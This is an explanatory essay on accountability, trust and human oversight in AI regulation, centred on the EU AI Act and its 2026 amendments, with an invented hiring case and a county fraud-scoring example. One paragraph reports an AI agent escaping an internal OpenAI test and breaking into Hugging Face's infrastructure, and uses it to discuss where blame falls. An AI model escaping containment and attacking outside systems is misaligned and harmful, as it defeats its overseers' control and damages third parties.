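# Trustworthiness and accountability as goals of AI regulation, and the oversight meant to prevent misuse

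## What trustworthiness, accountability and human agency mean in regulation

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of laws, standards and official guidance on how organisations build and use AI systems. It covers software that ranks loan applications as well as the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Governments' stated goals for regulation hardly differ, though they disagree about how much of it they want. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research network, describes an emerging consensus across European, British and OECD frameworks on principles including transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight and robustness.

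A company and its critics can both call for "accountability" and want quite different things, so such terms need to be defined before anyone can ask which laws achieve these goals.

### Accountability and its parts

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about the institutions of the European Union, and he wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether a given official was accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an *actor*, either a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can question the actor and judge its account, and the actor may face consequences.

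An arrangement that lacks any one of these parts is weaker than accountability. Without an identifiable actor, the forum has nobody to question. Without a forum, there is only transparency. A company that posts its test results on its website has informed the public, but nobody has the job of reading them or the right to ask what the company left out. Without the duty to explain, there is control, since orders and financial incentives can steer an actor's conduct without the actor ever giving reasons. If the public can comment on a plan but never judge the outcome, that is consultation, which Bovens keeps separate because accountability looks back at what an actor did.

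Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that the actor could face consequences. Some think that reporting, questioning and judging are enough. Bovens sides with those who require possible consequences, because that possibility separates being held to account from just providing information. The consequence can be a fine or bad publicity, and the forum need not impose it itself. In many countries, for example, an ombudsman has no formal power to punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting people redress.

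By this definition, much AI regulation isn't accountability by itself. A rule that a company must test its hiring software before selling it directs conduct in advance. It becomes accountability once an authority can demand the results, judge them inadequate and act. This distinction doesn't count against such rules, and it isn't sharp because, as Bovens points out, actors who expect hard questions later tend to adjust what they do beforehand.

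In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply the definition to machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. They draw four questions from it: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. They also add a moral element. Someone who caused harm through faulty action is a candidate for the role of actor, and someone who suffered the harm deserves a place in the forum, in person or through a representative such as a lawyer or an advocacy group.

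### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another. Trustworthiness is the other party's quality of deserving that trust. One can exist without the other for a long time. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, since they didn't know she was unqualified.

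In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that public debate focuses far too much on trust and too little on trustworthiness. Trust is easy to measure. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in the UK, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. But these figures don't help a patient decide whether to believe a particular doctor. The patient needs evidence of that doctor's honesty, competence and reliability, and good evidence is scarce, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Raising public trust in AI is therefore a doubtful goal for a government, since trust could rise because of better advertising rather than better systems.

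O'Neill argues that systems of accountability should put pressure on institutions to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use. A system can do the first without the second. She observed that trust had declined over two or three decades in which accountability in public life became more and more elaborate. This doesn't prove much, because some of the decline, as she concedes, reflects real malpractice, but her explanation for part of it is plausible. Much of the reporting was too complex for ordinary readers, and the simplified versions, such as school league tables, rested on assumptions that made them misleading.

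The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks software cannot be trustworthy. In *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), she writes that trust is a relation between peers. In her view, nobody should *need* to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people can check it. She wants companies to log who wrote which code and why, document their testing, and be liable for damage unless they can prove that they took due care.

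Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the concept of trust. To trust someone is to have confidence in them, think them competent and be vulnerable to what they do. All of this can be true of software. But trust also involves expecting the other party to act from goodwill or a sense of duty, which is why a breach feels like betrayal. A person whose lift breaks down is disappointed but doesn't feel betrayed. Ryan therefore argues that people can *rely* on AI but can't trust it, and that calling it trustworthy draws attention away from the people who develop and use it.

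Regulators could reply that they mean something more modest by "trustworthy". The EU's expert group on AI, in its 2019 guidelines, applied the word to the technology, the designers and organisations behind it, and the wider setting in which it is used. Ryan objects only to applying it to the technology. In regulatory usage, a trustworthy system is roughly one that works reliably for its purpose and has someone who must answer for it when it doesn't.

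One of Ryan's own examples supports the regulators. A sexist employer treats his female staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, though on Ryan's account they can't trust him. That may be right, but fear of sanctions is a large part of what regulation can offer, and the women are better off with it than without it. A law that made AI companies reliable only because they feared sanctions would still achieve a lot. Ryan's objection then holds only as a warning about language, because the sentence "this system is trustworthy" leaves out which company is meant.

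### Why AI makes blame hard to place

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were weakening accountability and identified four barriers to it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later reexamined these barriers in the context of machine learning and found that all four remain.

The *problem of many hands* arises when so many people contribute to a result that nobody can tell whose fault it was. Bovens describes this problem in government, where conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In machine learning, one group may define the task and gather the data, another choose the type of model, another train and compare versions, and another monitor the system in use. Smaller companies often start with a large company's ready-made model, which many people also contributed to. A bias can enter with the data and grow at each later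 step.

Programmers have also long presented *bugs* as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is to blame. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a statistical system makes mistakes even when it works as designed. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as expected if it performs as promised, and can blame a bug if it performs worse.

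People also use *the computer as a scapegoat*, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting. One example is the claim that a model "went rogue" in July 2026, when an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction) escaped from an internal OpenAI test and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) objects to this claim because OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced exploits, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. More broadly, DeBardeleben argues that the consequences of an AI system's bad actions fall on the people and institutions around it. The system has no job to lose, so it lacks a deterrent that employees face when they are tempted to cut corners.

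The remaining barrier is *ownership without liability*. Software companies own their products but disclaim responsibility for them in the terms of service that users click through.

Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to the way companies produce and sell software, and to the mystique around computers. None is inherent in software itself. Bryson adds that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are much harder to inspect than any program. She is right that opacity alone should excuse nobody. The comparison is less helpful for the problem of many hands. When a bank breaks the rules, a court can apply what Bovens calls corporate accountability and hold the organisation responsible without settling exactly what each employee did. But an AI product may combine parts from several companies, so someone still has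 to decide which organisation to hold responsible.

### Whose agency?

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity of individuals to make informed decisions. Regulation has to specify which individuals this means, and there are at least three possible answers.

One is the operator, the person who works with the system. "Human oversight" usually means that an operator reviews what a system produces or does and can override or stop it. Specialists distinguish a human *in the loop*, who takes part in decisions as they happen, from a human *on the loop*, who watches a system run and steps in when something looks wrong. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, oversight of high-risk systems must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems are those used for listed sensitive purposes,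 such as hiring or credit, or as safety parts of regulated products.

People affected by an AI system may never use it themselves. For a patient or a benefits claimant, agency means knowing that software played a part, being able to add facts or contest the result, and perhaps being able to refuse. A signed consent form is poor evidence of any of this. O'Neill describes medical consent forms so complex that patients sign without understanding them. Such forms may protect the doctor from liability, but they leave the patient no better informed.

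The public may also oppose any use of a system, however good its operators are. Institutional oversight addresses this concern by giving public bodies control over whether and how anyone may use a system. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, that such policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms, and that institutional oversight should become the central mechanism instead. Experiments on reviewers can test his claim that people cannot perform this oversight.

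Giving one group more agency can leave another with none. An employer can let its recruiters freely override a piece of software that applicants don't know exists. A city council that bans facial recognition exercises agency on residents' behalf by taking away police officers' choice to use it.

### A rejected job applicant

In an invented case, Inés and 2,000 other people apply for a job as a scheduler at a logistics firm. The firm uses a screening tool from a software company, which built it on a third company's language model. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100, and the firm has set the pass mark at 60. A recruiter looks over the results before the rejections go out. Inés, who spent two years out of work caring for her father, scores 54 and receives a rejection email. The tool marks down gaps in employment because people with gaps were rare among the past hires in its training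 data.

European law calls the software company the *provider*, which develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The logistics firm is the *deployer*, which uses the system in its own work.

The provider knows what data went into the tool and how it performed in tests. If the tool agreed with experienced recruiters 94% of the time, it would still disagree with them on about 120 of 2,000 applications, and the provider could call every one of those disagreements normal. The provider has never heard of Inés and may not know about the pass mark. It can fairly answer for the quality of the tool, the truth of its sales claims, and whether it warned buyers about employment gaps. It may try to pass some of the blame to the language model's maker, which will say it never designed the model for hiring.

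The employer knows the job, the pass mark and who passed, but probably not how the tool arrives at a score. Not knowing this is a weak defence, because the employer chose to buy the tool, set the pass mark at 60 and made the decision. It is therefore the obvious actor for a forum to start with.

If the tool rejects 1,700 people and the recruiter has four hours to check them, she can spend between eight and nine seconds on each. She sees a CV and a score of 54. On paper she has full power to override the score, and she answers to her manager for how she uses that power. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning from research on medicine that a person in this position can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures that began inside the system.

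A regulator learns of this only when somebody complains or it decides to look, but it may be the only party able to see the pattern. One rejection proves little, and it takes records on hundreds of applicants to show that the tool disadvantages carers. If the law allows, the regulator can demand those records from both companies, question them and impose a penalty. It is an actor as well as a forum, because it has to explain to a parliament or a court why it did or didn't investigate.

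Inés knows a fact that might have changed the outcome but has no way to submit it. A contributor to the American Philosophical Association's APA Blog (2023) pointed out that a computer can only process the kinds of data its designers equipped it to receive. She can't question the score and may not know she was given one. Nearly every part of Bovens's definition is present in this case, but the explanation is split between companies, and no forum has yet asked for it.

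Four views of AI regulation suggest different remedies for this case. Supporters of the first would have required the provider to show that the tool met set conditions, including a workable role for the recruiter, before any employer could use it. Advocates of public control would first ask whether software should screen job applicants at all, and where it is allowed, they would make the companies liable for the harm. Others focus on the few developers of the most capable models, and want them to disclose their safety practices, report incidents and submit to outside checks. A fourth group argues that unfair discrimination in hiring is already illegal whatever tool an employer uses, and that authorities should enforce existing laws before legislators add many more.

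## The case for requirements that systems must meet before use

Supporters of requirements before use argue that a person harmed by software usually sees only the outcome and seldom has the means to find out what produced it, so she may be unable to contest a score because she has never heard of it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives the example of hiring, where it is hard to tell whether a system treated an applicant unfairly if nobody can find out why it reached its result. Supporters conclude that a law that applies only after victims prove a wrong will miss most wrongs, and that the companies that build and use the system should have duties that apply before anyone gets hurt.

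In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued more generally that rules set in advance deter harm better than lawsuits when the party at fault will probably never be sued, or couldn't pay for all the damage it causes. Inés has perhaps lost a small chance at one job, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer even if she knew about the score. But the total loss may be large across 1,700 rejections and every other firm that bought the same tool. Shavell also argued, however, that lawsuits have an advantage when companies know more than regulators about the risks they create, as they often do. A legislator who doesn't know how hiring software goes wrong will write poor rules for it. The EU has tried to get around this by requiring companies to investigate their own risks and record what they find.

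Governments already regulate medicines and machinery before sale. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, and in 1965 European countries agreed that no company could sell a medicine without prior authorisation. Job applicants can't judge a hiring tool by reading a rejection email, just as patients can't judge a drug by looking at the tablet. A public authority studies a medicine's trial results and can refuse permission to sell it, whereas the maker of an ordinary machine usually checks its own product against the safety rules, signs a declaration and attaches Europe's CE mark. The AI Act treats hiring software like ordinary machinery, so the comparison with medicines makes the Act look somewhat stricter than it is.

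### From voluntary principles to binding law

The EU began with advisory guidelines. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, presented the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and turned this definition into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Under accountability, it asked for systems that outsiders can audit and for accessible redress when things go wrong.

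The group then tested a checklist with volunteers and published the final version in July 2020. The checklist was for self-assessment, and a company could answer every question badly and do nothing about it without breaking any rule.

Other voluntary frameworks from the period cover similar topics. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and updated them in 2024. Under the principles, those who develop and run AI should pursue inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, keep their systems robust and secure, and be accountable for how those systems work. Governments that sign up make a political commitment, but the principles do not bind companies.

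The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under the framework, an organisation assigns responsibilities and sets policies ("govern"), works out where a system will operate and whom it could affect ("map"), tests it ("measure"), and then decides which risks to treat and how ("manage"). A careful provider of hiring software could follow these steps and discover the problem with employment gaps. But NIST deliberately left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, and using the framework is voluntary. An organisation that follows it can give an account of its decisions, but there is no forum, in Bovens's sense, entitled to demand one.

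The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, turned much of the expert group's list into legal duties. It bans a few uses, sets disclosure rules for others, such as chatbots, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its longest list of duties concerns high-risk systems.

### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose that the company behind Inés's screening tool first sells it in January 2028, after the duties for hiring systems begin.

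The provider of a tool that screens job applicants must first classify it under the EU AI Act. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. In a release on its study of high-risk systems, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warned that a broad reading of this exemption could create loopholes, since a system that only handles files can still harm people if it handles them inaccurately. The screening tool does not qualify for the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is profiling.

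Article 9 requires a *risk management system*, a process that continues for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must take measures against them, test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, it is easily foreseeable that hiring software might penalize applicants for employment gaps. The provider would have to check for this, and if it didn't, a regulator could later ask why.

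Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These requirements address the source of Inés's trouble, which is that past hires don't represent the people who apply. Some biases are hard to find without sensitive data. To learn whether a tool marks down disabled applicants, for instance, the provider has to know which applicants are disabled, and European data protection law restricts the use of health data. The Act therefore lets providers use such data to find and correct bias if no other data will do, provided they keep the data secure, share them with nobody and delete them afterwards.

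The system must also record events automatically, so that someone can later trace what it did. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, while the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. Six months is short for a discrimination case. An applicant may not suspect discrimination until she has been rejected several times, and by then the log of the first rejection may be gone, unless the company chose to keep it longer or another law required it.

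Under Article 14, the provider has to design the tool so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the tool. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine and check its output less carefully. Busy recruiters may not manage to do these things, even with a tool designed this way. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the tool's accuracy and when it may go wrong.

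Before a system is sold, it must undergo a *conformity assessment*, the formal check that it meets these requirements. Providers of hiring tools carry out this check themselves. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require an outside assessor. The provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the tool in a public EU database. Authorities presume that a system complies if the provider has followed official European technical standards, so companies care a lot about when those standards appear.

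The employer, for its part, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor how the tool performs, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. That last duty would change Inés's position more than most of the technical ones, because she would at least know that the employer was using such a system and could ask about it.

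A provider that learns of a serious incident must report it to the authority in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and injuries, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could qualify. Inés could invoke Article 86, which entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must give the explanation. She could also complain to the authority.

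Fines for breaking the main duties reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Inés receives none of this money. The expert group had asked for accessible redress, but the Act gives her only notice, an explanation and somewhere to complain. She would have to seek compensation under other laws.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

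A provider can't know what pass mark each buyer will set, or how much time recruiters will have. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using a high-risk system.

The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, for how long, and how often. It identifies the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they could suffer. It explains how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including "arrangements for internal governance and complaint mechanisms" (text as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page). The deployer sends the result to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, and updates the assessment when circumstances change.

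Inés's prospective employer wouldn't have to do any of this. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. If a city council bought the same tool to hire its own schedulers, it would have to write an assessment. An applicant turned down by the council has lost no more than Inés has, so it is hard to justify the difference by the harm alone. The better defence is that public bodies hold power over people who can't go elsewhere, and that the paperwork would be a heavy burden for small private employers.

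The assessment's value depends largely on how seriously deployers take it. Article 27 doesn't require an authority to approve the assessment, or the deployer to drop the tool if the results are bad. Deployers don't have to consult the people affected either. Under the Act's Recital 96, they "could involve" representatives of those groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The network of Europe's national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), welcomed the assessment but urged the Commission to hold a meaningful public consultation on the questionnaire that deployers would fill in. The law professor Alessandro Mantelero had already set out a model template with the main elements of such a questionnaire in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), which also traced the duty's origins.

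The official draft came on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office wrote the draft with input from FRA. The questions follow the order of Article 27, and a draft notice explains who has to answer them and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the template on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers must use it, and an online version will make it easy to fill in. ENNHRI has therefore got its consultation, though late and on a finished draft. If the form is quick to complete, deployers may give it little thought. The trial could show whether the questions lead any of them to change their plans, if the AI Office asks about that as well as about convenience.

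### What the 2026 amendments changed

The duties for hiring systems were to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

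Article 111(2) sets a further deadline of 2 August 2030 for the public sector, but only for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. Summaries of the amendments often mention this date, though it was in the original Act too. The law firm Cooley, for example, describes it more broadly, as the new deadline for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities. Under the legal text, a benefits agency that buys a newly launched fraud-scoring system in 2028 gets no extra time, while an agency that already runs one has until August 2030 to bring it into line.

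The same paragraph is far more lenient for private deployers. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them indefinitely, unless its design changes significantly. The amending regulation clarifies that this exemption applies to the type and model of a system. If the screening company sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to new customers for years without meeting the requirements.

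| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed use such as hiring, first sold on or after 2 December 2027 | From the first sale |
| The same, first sold earlier, private deployer | Only after a significant change in design |
| The same, first sold earlier, for a public authority | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |
| AI in a regulated product, first sold on or after 2 August 2028 | From the first sale |
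| Part of certain large EU databases, in place before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The databases in the last row are systems for borders, visas, asylum and policing. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule that applies to them.

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The right to an explanation and the duty to report incidents are in a later chapter, which has applied since August 2026. But both concern "high-risk" systems, and the rules that define this category have been postponed. An applicant who demanded an explanation under Article 86 in December 2026 would probably hear that no hiring tool is legally high-risk yet.

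Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent. Deployers, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk, may now also process sensitive data to look for bias, under similar safeguards. Deployers may now base parts of their impact assessment on the data protection assessment they often have to write anyway. Companies somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized now get lighter paperwork and lower limits on fines.

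The amendments clarify that AI used in a product only for convenience or to improve performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. They also move machinery from the Act's main regime to the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

Legislators also tightened some rules. They added a ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes, in force since 2 December 2026. Cooley reports that Parliament and Council rejected the Commission's proposal to exempt providers who claim the "filter" from registering their systems, agreeing only to a simpler form. Companies that supply components, such as the language model inside Inés's tool, already had to agree in writing with the provider what information and technical access they would give it, and breaking that duty can now bring the larger fines. This helps with the problem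 of many hands, since the screening company will find it harder to claim not to know what its own tool is built on.

The AI Office also gained the sole power to supervise most systems built on a general-purpose model made by the system's provider or another company in the same group. It can inspect premises, demand access and explanations, and impose daily penalties. Inés's tool runs on another company's model, so her case would stay with a national authority. Equality bodies and similar agencies can obtain a company's AI Act documents through that authority, and they can still ask the company directly where other laws allow it.

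### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt accuse the EU of confusing trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The EU presents the Act as a way to make AI trustworthy, but the Act requires that a system's risks be acceptable. Trustworthiness comes in degrees and depends on what people can reasonably expect of the institutions behind a system, whereas a product's risks are either acceptable or not. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in the public sector's use of AI and concluded that the EU had a simplistic picture of trust and was overselling what its law could do.

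The wording of Article 9 supports them. The provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Inés bears it. She and the provider may well disagree about how many carers a tool may wrongly reject for the sake of speed. No outsider checks the provider's decision before a hiring tool is sold, so an employer who sees the CE mark learns that the provider believes its own product is good enough.

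A defender of the Act can reply that every safety law allows some risk. Regulators approve medicines with known side effects, and nobody thinks this makes approval meaningless. A hiring tool could avoid all wrongful rejections only by rejecting nobody, and human recruiters make mistakes too. Laux and colleagues were responding to the Commission's original proposal. The final Act added the fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation, which make deployers consider particular groups of people and answer to individuals.

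The reply answers the objection that any threshold is a mistake, but it is weaker on who sets the threshold. When a medicines regulator accepts a side effect, a public body has weighed evidence that the company might have preferred to play down. With hiring software, the company weighs the evidence itself, and a public body may review its judgment later. The additions to the final Act help only partly, because ordinary private employers don't have to write an impact assessment and public employers don't have to ask applicants what they think. The EU could meet most of the criticism by claiming only that a provider has checked for a list of stated risks and can show its work, which would be useful if an authority does ask to see that work.

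### Harms before the duties begin

The other objection is that employers already use screening tools, and the people these tools reject in 2026 and 2027 get none of the protections described above. The exemption for older systems makes matters worse because it rewards companies for launching before December 2027 and then leaving the design alone, even though the law is meant to make them improve their products.

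The exemption may be smaller in practice than it looks. Software companies update their products often, and a tool built on another company's language model may have to switch models when the old one is withdrawn. If authorities treat a new underlying model as a significant change in design, many tools will come under the Act within a few years. If they don't, a provider could replace nearly everything that determines Inés's score and still claim to be selling the same system.

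The EU's main defence for postponing the duties is that they weren't ready to apply. The technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. The amending regulation gives these delays as the reason for the new dates, since they would have made companies' costs higher than planned. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, relays the EU institutions' description of the package as "simplification without deregulation". The EU can also point to rules that apply in the meantime. Data protection and equality laws already apply to hiring software, and the Act's own bans, including one on most systems that infer workers' emotions, have applied since February 2025.

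This is a fair defence of some delay. Duties that nobody can interpret and no authority enforces would mostly have created work for consultants and cost careful companies more than careless ones. But standards are only one way to show compliance. A provider can discover that its tool penalises carers, and tell an employer, without a finished standard. Legislators could have postponed the formal conformity assessment and still required employers to tell applicants about the software from August 2026, which costs little and needs no technical standard. In its statement on the 2025 study, which was completed before the Commission proposed the amendments, FRA welcomed simpler rules but "not at the expense of fundamental rights". The delay leaves applicants without notice for sixteen months, which harms those rights, though to a limited extent.

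Some critics of the delay think the law is too strict. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. She and the people who want the duties sooner disagree about nearly everything else, but both have reason to dislike a postponement that left most of the requirements for a hiring tool unchanged. The Commission now has until December 2027 to get the standards and guidance finished. If they are late again, companies can make the same case for delay that succeeded in 2026.

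## The case for public control and company liability

Even if the AI Act's duties for hiring tools applied today, the provider of Inés's screening tool would still decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, and the employer would still decide whether to use the tool. Advocates of public control object to both. They want people outside the companies to decide whether anyone may use AI for a given purpose, and they want companies to pay when their systems cause harm. Campaigners usually make these demands together, though a person could accept one and reject the other.

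### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that guests didn't know who else was coming until they arrived, and that the organisers deliberately excluded the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the institute said companies tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. In March the institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

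Its 33 principles fall under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience (mainly childhood, family and community), preserving human agency and liberty, and holding AI companies responsible and accountable. By 5 December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. The signatories include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The AI industry had no part in the drafting, but Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has signed.

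The signatories want people to have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". The power to proscribe would let people forbid a system altogether, which goes further than the stop button that the AI Act requires. If it isn't obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, an independent body would have to review the system before development and could prohibit it. Decisions about AI's role in transforming work and civic life would need democratic support.

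Developers and deployers would be liable for defects, for misrepresenting what a system can do, and for inadequate safety controls. Time limits on lawsuits would allow for harms that emerge slowly. Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. After any harm, it should be possible to find out why it happened and who is responsible.

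That last principle describes what would solve the problem of many hands but doesn't provide it. Three companies had a part in Inés's score, and a rule that developers and deployers are both liable doesn't settle how much each owes. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote in its endorsement that some liability provisions "will need elaboration". The independent review wouldn't help Inés either, since a tool that scores CVs hardly counts as a highly autonomous system.

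### What voters chose

The organisers ran their own poll on the principles with the firm Tavern Research, surveying 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026 (margin of error 4.7 points). The questionnaire, Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), presented pairs of opposing statements. In the broadest pair, the first statement began "AI should serve people, not replace them". It called for humans to stay in charge of powerful systems, for protection of children, families and privacy, for limits on concentrated power, and for accountability when systems cause harm. The other began "AI progress should move fast, with freedom to build and deploy powerful systems", and called for policymakers to keep barriers low and "liability narrow". Respondents chose the first statement by 80% to 10%, with 10% unsure. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 89%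 of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's chose it.

Another pair of statements dealt with liability. The first was that those who build AI "must be responsible for harms it causes", under clear safety standards and real oversight. The second was that accountability "should focus on real negligence and fraud", because sweeping liability would make developers "afraid to ship". Respondents preferred the first by 72% to 15%, with 13% unsure.

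The organisers wrote both sides of each choice and put several policies into each statement. A voter who mainly wants to keep chatbots away from children would probably pick the first statement in the broad pair, whatever she thinks about lawsuits. Voters could not choose a middle position, such as keeping ordinary negligence law and enforcing it better. The institute also had a stake in the answer, since it was spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign about AI, according to a press release by Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*.

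AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that compared specific policies with each other. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. American voters seem to want binding rules, but it is less clear that they want companies to pay for harms that nobody could have prevented, or a public vote on each new system.

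### How long the alliance can last

Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America agree on little else, and an alliance like this could break up once somebody has to draft a bill. One signatory, Humans First, has already given up on working across party lines. It held a meeting of left and right in New York in March 2026 and relaunched a month later as a conservative group. Its new leader, Amy Kremer, said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the original idea "just wasn't going to work" because the two sides operate so differently.

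The group kept its demands after the change, however. In May it published a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, urged the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were due to appear together in September at an event on "pro-human" AI, which suggests that politicians who disagree on most issues could still vote for the same narrow law.

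The alliance seems fairly united on checking powerful models, but much less so on workers' rights. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter from more than 40 groups asking Congress to protect workers from harmful uses of AI and to let states go further than federal law. The Future of Life Institute added its name later. Conservative signatories of the declaration, such as the Institute for Family Studies, did not sign the letter, though its organisers may never have asked them.

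### Green's two-stage test

The declaration leaves open how the public would exercise its control. Ben Green (2022) had already proposed a procedure for government agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that human reviewers can't be relied on to catch errors. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence, and then get public approval before using it.

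Suppose a county pays housing benefit to 40,000 households, and a company offers it a tool that scores each claim for the risk of fraud. The county plans to suspend payments to the 2,000 households with the highest scores until a caseworker has checked them. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, there are 400 to find. If the tool puts 280 of these in its top 2,000, it finds 14 times as many as a random check of 2,000 claims would, and the company can fairly call it effective. But the other 1,720 households, or 86% of those whose payments are suspended, have done nothing wrong.

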